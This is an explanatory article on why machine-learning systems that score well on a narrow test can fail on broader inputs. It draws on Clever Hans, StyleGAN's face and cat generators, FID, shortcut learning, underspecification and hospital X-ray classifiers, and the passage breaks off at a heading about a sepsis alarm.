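# The narrow-task illusion: why a model can look capable on a restricted problem and fail on a slightly broader one

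## What does it mean to say that a model only looks capable?

A machine-learning system can do very well on a restricted set of inputs and then do badly when that set widens a little. "Narrow-task illusion" is a convenient label for the mistake of seeing good results on a narrow task and concluding that the system can do a broader one. A narrow task has restricted subjects, wording, setting or length, and the broader task lifts one or more of those restrictions. The inference is wrong even though the score may be entirely accurate. Researchers have no established term for this mistake and mostly write about distribution shift, generalisation or the validity of tests.

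The best-known case is a horse named Hans, which Oskar Pfungst described in detail in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, taught Hans to tap out answers with a forefoot. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, give the weekday of a date and identify the discordant note in a chord. That September, a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined him over two days. They divided up the task of watching von Osten's head, eyes and hands for signals, and saw none. Their signed statement ruled out tricks and any kind of unintentional sign known at the time. They should perhaps have been more bothered by five tests in which von Osten asked Hans to calculate with a number that another man had given the horse while von Osten was away. Hans nearly always tapped the number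 itself instead of doing the calculation.

Pfungst, Stumpf's assistant, then changed the conditions one at a time, beginning with whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he held up numerals so that only the horse could see them. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. For comparison, he ran the same kinds of test with a questioner who knew the answer.

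| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Find a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The other condition was whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where the questioner was in view, but in only two of the 35 where the questioner was certainly out of view. Pfungst classed another 11 tests as undecided because Hans strained so hard to look round that he might have seen the questioner. With the smaller blinders that von Osten preferred, 39 of 108 tests were undecided, and Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the undecided tests as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse appeared to need no visual help.

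Hans needed to see the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making Hans give wrong answers. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort came out the same way. Horse researchers still take precautions against such cues. In *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, the experimenter who handled the objects did not know in advance when the rewarded side would switch, and for the first six of sixteen horses an animal trainer watched the experimenters' posture and gaze.

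Hans really did answer correctly at least nine times in ten when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The questioner's head movement was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in general. *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025) gives the modern example of a system that recognises animals in photographs by the background.

### Models, test sets and input distributions

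In machine learning, a model is a function f that turns an input x, such as a photograph or a question, into an output f(x), such as a label or an answer. Developers set the function's adjustable numbers by running a training procedure on a collection of examples called the training set. They keep other examples back as a test set and count how many the trained model gets right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on. A benchmark is a test set that many developers share and use to rank their models.

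The input distribution, p, describes which inputs a system receives and how often each kind occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that a system met in training or testing and those it now receives. With these terms one can write down what a score measures. The expected performance of a model f under an input distribution p is

S(f, p) = Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, p(x) is the share of inputs that are x, and t is 1 if f(x) is a correct answer to x and 0 if it is not. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, has the same quantity in terms of error: an average loss over the distribution of future cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, expected error and expected performance add up to 1.

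Nobody can compute this sum directly, because that would require a list of all future inputs and their frequencies. A test instead takes an average over M sampled items. If those items come from p, the average is an unbiased estimate, which may be too high or too low on any one test but is correct on average. The University of Edinburgh notes call sampling from p a big assumption that is usually wrong, because the world changes. If the items come from another distribution, q, the average estimates S(f, q), and adding more items from q makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to S(f, p).

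So a score always belongs to one distribution, even when people quote it without naming one. In the numeral tests, Hans gave about 41 right answers out of 42 when the questioner knew the answer, and about 4 out of 49 when the questioner didn't. His pooled score over the 91 tests is roughly 50%, but that figure depends on how many tests of each kind Pfungst ran, and it doesn't describe how the horse performed in either condition.

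A more ordinary case (the numbers are invented) is a program that reads forms. It reads 97% of typed forms correctly and 70% of handwritten ones. The office that buys it receives 40% typed forms and 60% handwritten. Expected performance in that office is

0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.388 + 0.420 = 0.808

or 80.8%. If the vendor tested on typed forms only, the vendor's 97% is true, and the office will still see about 19 errors per hundred forms where it expected three. An office with 90% typed forms would get 94.3% from the same program.

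The choice of distribution can also change which program scores higher. A rival program that reads 90% of typed forms and 80% of handwritten ones scores seven points lower on the typed-only test, but it reads 84% of the forms in the first office correctly and is the better purchase there.

In the preprint *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of reversal for one property of test items, their difficulty. They treat a benchmark as a set of equal weights placed along a scale from easy to hard. Two models that do equally well on easy questions and differ on hard ones will look nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions. They prove that the lead a benchmark shows can differ from the lead under the intended mix of difficulties by at most L × W. W is the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along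 the scale to match the intended mix, and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. If the true lead is larger than L × W, the ranking cannot flip. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, the questions would have to move by at least a tenth of the whole scale, on average, to lie evenly along it. This shows that a plain average weights difficulty in a way few leaderboard readers would choose, but not that those ten benchmarks mislead any particular user, because an even spread is only the default they use when nobody knows the real mix.

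Mansouri and Arai (2026) argue in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that a score is evidence only for the response it records. If two situations leave the same record but call for different actions, studying the score more carefully can't settle which action to take, and someone has to measure something else. The September commission was in much this position, because a horse that counts and a horse that watches heads leave the same record as long as a questioner who knows the answer stands in view. In replays of existing data, the preprint's procedure of measuring the missing response cut false decisions from 20.3% to 0.128% on JARVIS, a materials data set, and from 1.19% to 0.027% on Tox21, a toxicity data set. The size of the benefit appears to depend on how much the original score left open.

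### Four ways to broaden a task

Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) makes the general observation that a wider scope often costs an AI system accuracy, because such systems can generalise poorly to truly novel tasks. "Wider" can mean several things, though, and a system may cope with one kind of widening and fail at another. Four kinds cover most of the cases:

- More varied subjects. A phone app names the birds in a back garden reliably, and its owner takes it to the coast and points it at gulls. Janelle Shane's example of an image generator that drew convincing faces and distorted cats belongs here.
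- Changed wording or format. A calendar program understands "lunch on 4 March at one" and makes nothing of "lunch a week on Wednesday, usual time".
- A new site or setting. A camera reads number plates at the entrance of a covered car park, and the operator moves it to an open road with rain and headlights.
- More steps. An assistant finds the right train when somebody asks for a train. Asked to plan the whole trip, it has to find the train, notice that the connection leaves from another station, and book a hotel for the correct night.

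Hans failed when the setting changed. The sums and numerals stayed the same, and only what the questioner knew and where he stood were different. Changes of setting are also easy to find outside the laboratory. WILDS, a benchmark of ten data sets built by the Stanford AI Lab, covers shifts that occur naturally, including those between cameras, hospitals, countries, time periods and users. It separates two situations that the formula also separates. In subpopulation shift, the kinds of input stay the same but their proportions change, as with the typed and handwritten forms. In domain generalisation, the system meets inputs from a related but distinct source, such as a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set. Old results can be reweighted for new proportions if the tester scored each kind of input separately, but there are no old results to reweight for a hospital where nobody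 has tested the system.

In practice, a change of use often combines several of the four. A hospital that adopts a program from elsewhere may have different scanners, different patients, and staff who write their notes in a different format.

### Overfitting, leakage and difficulty

An overfitted model follows its training examples too closely, including their accidental features, and therefore does worse on new examples from the same distribution. People sometimes use the word more loosely for any disappointing model. The University of Edinburgh notes illustrate overfitting with curves of increasing flexibility fitted to a few points. The error on the training points falls with every added degree of flexibility, but the error on fresh points is lowest for the fifth-order curve, and the ninth-order curve shows clear signs of overfitting. The notes add that a precise definition is hard to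 find, since one textbook version would apply to almost every model ever fitted. Developers can even overfit to a test set, by repeatedly adjusting a model after looking at its test score. The notes mention a competitor on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, who reached second place on the public leaderboard this way but fell below one of the supplied baselines when the organisers ranked the entries on a second test set.

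A fresh test set from the same source exposes overfitting but not the narrow-task illusion. Von Osten, for example, had not drilled Hans on every combination of numbers, according to a supplement to Pfungst's book, so he took the horse's right answers to new problems as proof that it had grasped what numbers mean. He was being careful by the standard of a held-out test. But every new problem came from the old distribution, and Hans could still see a questioner who knew the answer. The supplement calls it regrettable that von Osten never tried something like the cube root of 729, presumably because a correct answer from a horse that nobody had taught about roots would have made even him suspicious.

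Leakage is a fault in the test itself. During training, the model gets information it will not have in use, most simply because the training set contains test items or near copies of them. In 2017 a reader asked Andrew Ng's research group about its random split of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, because images of one patient could fall in both the training and test sets, and the model might recognise the patient's anatomy instead of disease. Leakage makes a score too high even for the narrow task, and repairing the split lowers it. With the narrow-task illusion, the test may need no repair, because the score is accurate for the inputs it was measured on.

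Difficulty is harder to separate from breadth. If a pupil can multiply two-digit numbers but fails with six-digit ones, the second exercise is simply harder, and the earlier success was not an illusion. A workable check is whether the change would trouble a person who had the ability in question. Moving to six-digit numbers troubles even people who can multiply, but hiding the answer from the questioner makes a sum no harder for anyone who can add. Hans's drop from 29 right answers to 3 therefore badly damaged the claim that he could add.

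Statistical measures of difficulty do not by themselves distinguish questions that are hard for everybody from questions that are hard only for models. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model j gets an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θⱼ − bᵢ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. The difficulties are estimated from which models solved which questions, so a question that most models fail because its format is unfamiliar will be rated as hard even if a person would find it trivial. Comparing models with people is also less straightforward when a task has more steps, because a longer task gives both more chances to slip. In that case, it is more useful to compare how much worse each gets as the task grows.

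## Why did an image generator draw convincing faces and distorted cats?

In December 2018 three researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a program that produces realistic pictures of people who don't exist. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated pictures and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the generator so that its pictures become harder to tell from the photographs. Nobody gives the program a description of a face, so it has to learn what faces look like from what the photographs have in common.

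Karras, Laine and Aila collected 70,000 portraits from Flickr to train the face generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Software aligned and cropped every portrait, and online workers removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. The people differ widely in age, ethnicity and accessories, but their eyes and mouths sit in nearly the same place in every picture. Live Science's *AI Sucks at Making Adorable Cat Photos* called the generated faces flawless.

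The researchers also trained the same design on bedrooms, cars and cats. The cat pictures came from the internet and were not aligned. In February 2019 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes the blog AI Weirdness, reviewed the results. The fur was good, but the legs and tails were often in the wrong places. In pictures of several kittens, one was usually normal and the rest "haunted". Some cats had blocks of meme text across them, because many of the training pictures did, and quite a few resembled Grumpy Cat, a cat with many photographs online. Shane told Live Science that the training set had upside-down cats and cats curled up in a ball. Other pictures showed several cats, or people.

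The people in the generated cat pictures looked even worse than the cats. Shane attributed the difference between the two versions of StyleGAN entirely to the training data, which is probably right because the design and training set-up were the same. Shorter training doesn't explain the distorted cats, because the discriminator processed 70 million images (with repeats) for cats and 25 million for faces. Karras and colleagues themselves blamed the cats' poorer quality on variation in pose, zoom level and background.

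StyleGAN receives extra random numbers for details that can fall anywhere without changing the picture much. In the portraits, these numbers moved individual hairs. In the cat pictures, they moved fur and background, but also the paws, which have to be at the end of a leg.

### One cat in one pose

In April 2020 Shane tried the reverse on AI Weirdness, narrowing the task to pictures of her own cat in roughly one pose. She had already trained StyleGAN2, the 2019 successor to StyleGAN, on screenshots from a television baking show, and it had produced people with the wrong number of faces. This time she filmed her cat sitting still for two minutes, extracted 3,934 frames, and trained StyleGAN2 on them for about five hours. Of the four pictures she described, two were all right apart from the whiskers, one had two pupils in one eye, and one had a doglike nose and a blurred body. She judged them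 much better than the baking pictures.

Shane's test was informal. She didn't score the results, and she started from a network that could already draw human faces, so it didn't have to learn edges and hair from scratch. Frames from a two-minute video are also nearly copies of each other, so the network may have been reproducing frames more than drawing a cat. Comparing poses within the same network avoids most of these problems. The cat had spent most of the time looking off to the right, and the network drew that pose best.

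Shane's cats illustrate her maxim that a narrower task makes an AI seem smarter. In a talk for the finance research firm G-Research, just after showing the cats, she said of today's algorithms that "the narrower the problem that you give them", the better they do. The 2020 post ends by advising people who train a generator at home that a simpler and more consistent subject gives more recognisable results. Both statements are about how well the system performs, while the maxim is about how smart it seems to an observer, who may not notice how narrow the problem was.

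In the same talk, Shane added that people aren't always good at judging which problems are narrow. In Michigan State University's *So Smart It's Stupid* (2022), she gave the example of chess and Go, which people admire because they find them difficult, even though the board limits what can happen. Folding laundry has no such prestige, but it was an unsolved problem in machine learning at the time.

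### How researchers score a generator

Shane judged the pictures by eye, but researchers usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) still calls it the most popular measure of its kind.

FID compares two collections of pictures, typically 50,000 real ones and 50,000 generated ones. The tester feeds each picture to Inception, a classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it assigns a label. For each collection, the tester calculates the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. FID is the distance between the two sets of statistics. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero.

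If Inception produced only one number per picture, the formula would be

FID = (mᵣ − m_g)² + (sᵣ − s_g)²

where m is the average, s is the spread (the standard deviation), and the subscripts stand for real and generated. Suppose the real cat pictures have an average of 5 and a spread of 2. A generator with an average of 5 and a spread of 0.5 draws much the same cat every time, and it scores 1.5², or 2.25. Another generator has the right spread but an average of 6.5, so its cats are as varied as real ones and all slightly off. It also scores 2.25. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, list this among the measure's known faults: it folds realism and variety into one value.

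Heusel and colleagues checked FID by damaging real pictures with blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and found that it rose steadily as the damage increased. The table gives FIDs from the StyleGAN paper and from later StyleGAN2 runs by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who used the same picture size throughout.

| Training pictures | StyleGAN (picture size in pixels) | StyleGAN2, all at 256 × 256 |
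|---|---|---|
| Faces | 4.40 (1024 × 1024) | 5.30 |
| Cars | 3.27 (512 × 384) | 5.65 |
| Cats | 8.53 (256 × 256) | 8.25 |
| Bedrooms | 2.65 (256 × 256) | – |
| Places | – | 12.96 |

Faces score better than cats in both columns, as Shane's account would suggest. But bedrooms have the best score of all, and a bedroom doesn't seem an especially uniform subject. Neither comparison is reliable, because FIDs from different data sets are not strictly comparable. Any FID from a finite sample has some error, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that there is no particular reason for the error to be the same for different sets of pictures. The error also depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019), so it can distort a ranking even on a single data set.

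Comparing faces and cats has a more basic problem. ImageNet has several categories of cat but none for a person or a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated picture most influenced FID. In the cat pictures, the influence fell much more on the subject than it did in the portraits. The most influential parts of the portraits were mostly outside the face, where Inception detected things like seat belts and bow ties, so the face score partly measures clothing and accessories.

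They also showed that FID can change a lot when the pictures barely do. They generated 250,000 faces and sampled 50,000 of them, weighting the sample to match the real portraits' statistics. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a major breakthrough, but the selected faces weren't clearly better.

FID may also give too little weight to the distortions in the cats. In the StyleGAN2 paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), Karras, Laine and colleagues compared two generators that both scored 8.53 on cats, although one drew visibly better cats. They suspected that classifiers trained on ImageNet respond more to texture than to shape, so a picture with convincing fur can score well even if the animal's body is wrong. If so, the two cat scores in the table probably overstate the quality of the cats. The pictures are better evidence of the difference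 between StyleGAN's faces and its cats than the scores are.

### Why variety is expensive

An example with invented numbers shows why pose and framing might matter so much. Suppose photographs vary in three independent ways, with four settings each. That makes 64 combinations, so 70,000 photographs would include about 1,090 examples of each. If they vary in eight such ways, there are 65,536 combinations, and the same collection would include about one example of each.

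A generator can learn fur from one picture and lighting from another, so it doesn't need an example of every combination. Legs are harder, because where they belong depends on the pose and the camera angle together. *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (Shane, 2019) describes a similar difficulty for a programmer writing rules to recognise a cat. A list of two eyes, two ears, a nose and a tail also fits a mouse or a giraffe, and it helps little when the cat has curled up or turned away.

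Karras and colleagues expected poor results wherever training examples are sparse, and called this an open problem for all generative models. To avoid it, they used a known method called the "truncation trick", which pulls each picture towards the average of everything the generator produces. This usually improves average quality but loses some variety. They applied it to the sample pictures in the paper, but not when computing FID. A reader who judged StyleGAN by the printed faces was therefore judging it on a somewhat narrower task than the one used to compute its FID of 4.40.

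Intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe a data set, is the formal counterpart of "independent ways of varying". It can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search distance takes in twice as many neighbours when points are spread along a line, four times as many on a flat sheet, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 numbers, but the estimated dimension of the collection was only 26 to 43, depending on how many neighbours were used. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 9 to 26, and it was lower than ImageNet's whatever number of neighbours was used. As a check, they applied the method to artificial pictures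 from a generator with ten inputs left free, and the estimates settled near ten.

Pope and colleagues then tested whether dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, with the dimension set at 16, 32, 64 or 128, and trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. The higher the dimension, the more examples a classifier needed to reach a given error rate. Enlarging the pictures without adding variation made little difference. Four real data sets mostly followed the same pattern, with some exceptions when examples were few, and they concluded that dimension matters but isn't the only factor.

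Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, worked out what this might cost in model size. They picture a network as dividing the space of possible inputs into small regions and fitting a simple linear approximation in each. In d dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2ᵈ times as many of them, and so about 2ᵈ times as many parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). The error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power. Putting these together, with L for the loss and N for the number of parameters,

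L ∝ N^(−4/d)

To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply the size of the model by 2^(d/4). At d = 20, which is within the range for celebrity faces, the factor is 2⁵, or 32. At d = 40, roughly the figure for ImageNet, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

These multiples apply to StyleGAN only by analogy. Sharma and Kaplan tested their theory on small networks that imitated other networks, on image classifiers and on language models, but not on image generators. A GAN's training loss depends on how two networks perform against each other, so it needn't fall in the same way as the generator grows, and FID differs from both kinds of loss. Pope and colleagues also measured dimension in the pixels, whereas Sharma and Kaplan measured it inside the trained network. A classifier can discard variation there if it doesn't affect the label, but a generator has to draw all of it.

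The formula is also closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because loss can fall faster when the data has some simple structure. For one family of language models, the observed rate of improvement corresponded to a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. If the data splits into independent parts whose losses add up, only the part with the largest dimension matters in the formula. If a generator learned backgrounds separately from cats, its rate of improvement would then depend only on whichever had the larger dimension. The analogy makes it plausible that cats are harder to learn than faces, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much harder.

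### Was the design to blame?

Generating ImageNet pictures is a much broader task than generating cats, and early attempts to train StyleGAN on ImageNet went badly. The writer Gwern, who had tried it in 2020, suspected that the design might be fundamentally limited for very diverse pictures. This was reasonable, since StyleGAN's inventors had made its design more restrictive than a standard generator's in order to control features such as pose and hair separately.

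Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (*StyleGAN-XL*, 2022) blamed the training strategy instead. They started with StyleGAN3, then the newest version, and changed one or two things at a time. Every model in the table had the same training budget, equivalent to 15 days on one graphics processor, and generated ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

| Version (each keeps the earlier changes) | FID |
|---|---|
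| StyleGAN3 | 53.57 |
| Discriminator works on features from a pretrained network; shorter random input | 22.98 |
| Generator receives pretrained descriptions of each category | 20.91 |
| Training starts with tiny pictures and adds resolution in stages | 19.51 |
| Two different pretrained networks supply the features | 12.43 |
| A classifier checks that each picture fits its category (StyleGAN-XL) | 12.24 |

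The twelvefold difference between the 53.57 and StyleGAN's 4.40 on faces shows very little about how much harder the broader task was, because the two figures come from different versions, picture sizes and training budgets as well as different data. Comparing the figures within the column is sounder, because the data, picture size and training budget stay fixed. With full training, StyleGAN-XL reached 1.81, against 6.02 for BigGAN, until then the strongest GAN on ImageNet.

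StyleGAN-XL learns with the help of networks trained on ImageNet, and FID depends on another such network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that this combination can make a generator look better than it is. In their own test on faces, a GAN trained with such help matched StyleGAN2's FID while drawing more distorted faces. Sauer and colleagues had anticipated this problem and also computed the distance with an untrained network in place of Inception. StyleGAN-XL still beat BigGAN (1.82 against 6.09, where lower is better), so the shared training data can't fully explain its advantage. BigGAN had higher precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones (0.86 against 0.77), while StyleGAN-XL's pictures were more varied.

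"Training, not design" slightly overstates the role of training in this result. The largest improvement in the table came from combining a new training method with a cut in the generator's random input from 512 numbers to 64. Sauer and colleagues chose the smaller input partly because Pope and colleagues had estimated that ImageNet has a dimension of around 40. The final model was also three times the size of a standard StyleGAN3. But it kept the style-based core, which had been the suspected cause of the problem. Gaps of this kind can therefore close, and the distorted cats of 2019 were poor evidence of the design's limits.

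The ImageNet scores average over every category, so they don't show how good the cats became. Anyone who has used a recent image generator has probably seen well-formed cats in awkward poses, though that is only an impression.

### Counting, clocks and physics

StyleGAN took no instructions. It turned random numbers into a picture, and the picture only had to look real. Most people now type a request, so a generator can also fail by not following it, such as by drawing four realistic cats when asked for five.

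FID is badly suited to finding such errors because it compares whole collections of images and never checks a picture against its request. According to earlier work that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite, FID also responds mainly to one object when a picture contains several. In a video, every frame can look like a good photograph even though a ball changes colour as it passes behind a sofa. FID would miss this because it treats each frame as a separate image.

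A useful test needs requests whose results a person can check. For counting, a tester can ask for every number of cats from one to ten and count them. For spatial relations, the tester can ask for a cat to the left of a dog and then for the reverse, since a generator that always puts the cat on the left gets the first request right even if the word "left" has no effect on its output. For clocks, the tester can ask for twenty-five to four rather than ten past ten, since advertisers often photograph watches at about ten past ten. For video, the tester can ask for one object to pass behind another and compare how it looks before and after.

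A low FID on faces, cats or even all of ImageNet doesn't predict the result of any of these tests. The generators of 2025 and 2026 need separate scores for each kind of request, and for ordinary and unusual cases.

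## Why do classifiers pass their own test set and fail on new data?

A classifier assigns each input to a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its test items usually come from the same source as its training examples. Anyone can count the legs in a generated image, but a classifier returns only a label, and we can tell very little from a correct label about which features of the input produced it.

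### How a shortcut forms

Photographs of cows are a standard example. The failure develops in four steps:

1. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so grass and the label "cow" go together.
2. Training changes the network in whatever way reduces its errors. Detecting grass reduces them, whether or not the network has learned anything about cows.
3. The test photographs come from the same collection. Their cows also stand on grass, and the network scores well.
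4. Somebody photographs a cow on a beach, and the network gets it wrong.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, reproduced this sequence by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have worked: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. Once position no longer predicted the category, it did no better than guessing, so it had been using position. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

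A network's design partly determines which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, couldn't have learned the position shortcut. But standard convolutional networks learn other shortcuts, such as relying on texture. They classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant, and the same weakness may have made StyleGAN's cats seem better than they were. A larger dataset doesn't reliably help either, because if the added photographs also show cows on grass, a network can still use the grass to identify the cows.

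### Equal scores, different models

The star-and-moon network could have learned shape instead, and its test score would have been just as good. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. As before, let q be the distribution behind the test set and p the one in use. Two models f and g can have S(f, q) ≈ S(g, q) while S(f, p) and S(g, p) are far apart, so adding test items from q won't show which model will do better on p.

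To see how much this matters, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then tested all 50 on damaged versions of the test pictures and on photographs from a separate collection called ObjectNet.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
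|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

If the scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best copy got about 25% right and the worst about 15%. Accuracy on the undamaged pictures did not reliably predict which copies these would be, so a developer who kept the copy with the highest test score would be picking more or less at random for performance on pixelated pictures.

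The seed explains the differences between copies, but not the fall from 76% to 20% that all 50 shared, or their uniformly poor results on ObjectNet. Underspecification is therefore only part of the explanation for bad results on new data, and in this experiment the smaller part.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of pictures from the new camera doesn't easily explain the difference. Two copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but on the new one, one copy's probabilities were markedly more trustworthy than the other's. A clinic with the new camera could receive either copy, and the developer's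 test report would look the same.

Some shortcuts turn up in every copy of a model. Doctors often mark the skin around suspicious moles with surgical ink, and one skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier can't get the best possible score on a collection of such photographs without using it. Retraining with another seed won't remove this kind of shortcut, so the developer has to change the data. With underspecification, a good model may already be among the copies, and the developer needs a test that picks it out.

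### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence because their patients, machines and practices differ. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. The NIH images are the same ones as in the earlier example of leakage, but this study kept all of each NIH or Mount Sinai patient's images on the same side of the split.

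The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
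| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five results at an outside hospital were significantly worse than the corresponding internal result. The exceptions were the two single-hospital models tested at Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise, and the true value of the one reported as 0.725 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81.

The 0.931 looks like a benefit of more training data, but most of it probably isn't. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Of all the pneumonia X-rays from the two hospitals, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20.1% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Now take a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Counting ties within a hospital as half, its AUC is

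½ × (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857

This rule scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test set. Their networks could easily have used it, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals.

Knowing the hospital doesn't help a model rank two patients from the same hospital. When the researchers tested the combined model on one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai and 0.733 on NIH. Its 0.815 at Indiana is no worse than either. So the pooled score had exaggerated how well the model recognised pneumonia, and its performance didn't get noticeably worse at Indiana.

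An experiment with artificial groups of patients supports this reading. Each group had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and only the share with pneumonia at each hospital varied. With equal shares, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score on its own test set rose, but its score at Indiana did not. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the other differences between the hospitals stayed the same.

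COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many early ones learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. They took 408 positive images from an online repository, which had gathered them from publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH collection. The detector did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

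The researchers then edited images to find the cause. X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. Pasting in a marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients' positions differed between the sources.

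The drop could also have come from differences in the positive images. Those from publications may have shown unusually obvious disease, while the Spanish positives were identified by laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also remained with simpler models. A detector trained on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, did badly on the first data set.

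Later work found that the problem varied between collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that each look for one shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, which had supplied the Spanish positives. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a collection can be free of these two shortcuts and still contain others, and the Spanish negatives had come from a separate repository. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

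### A sepsis alarm that missed two patients in three

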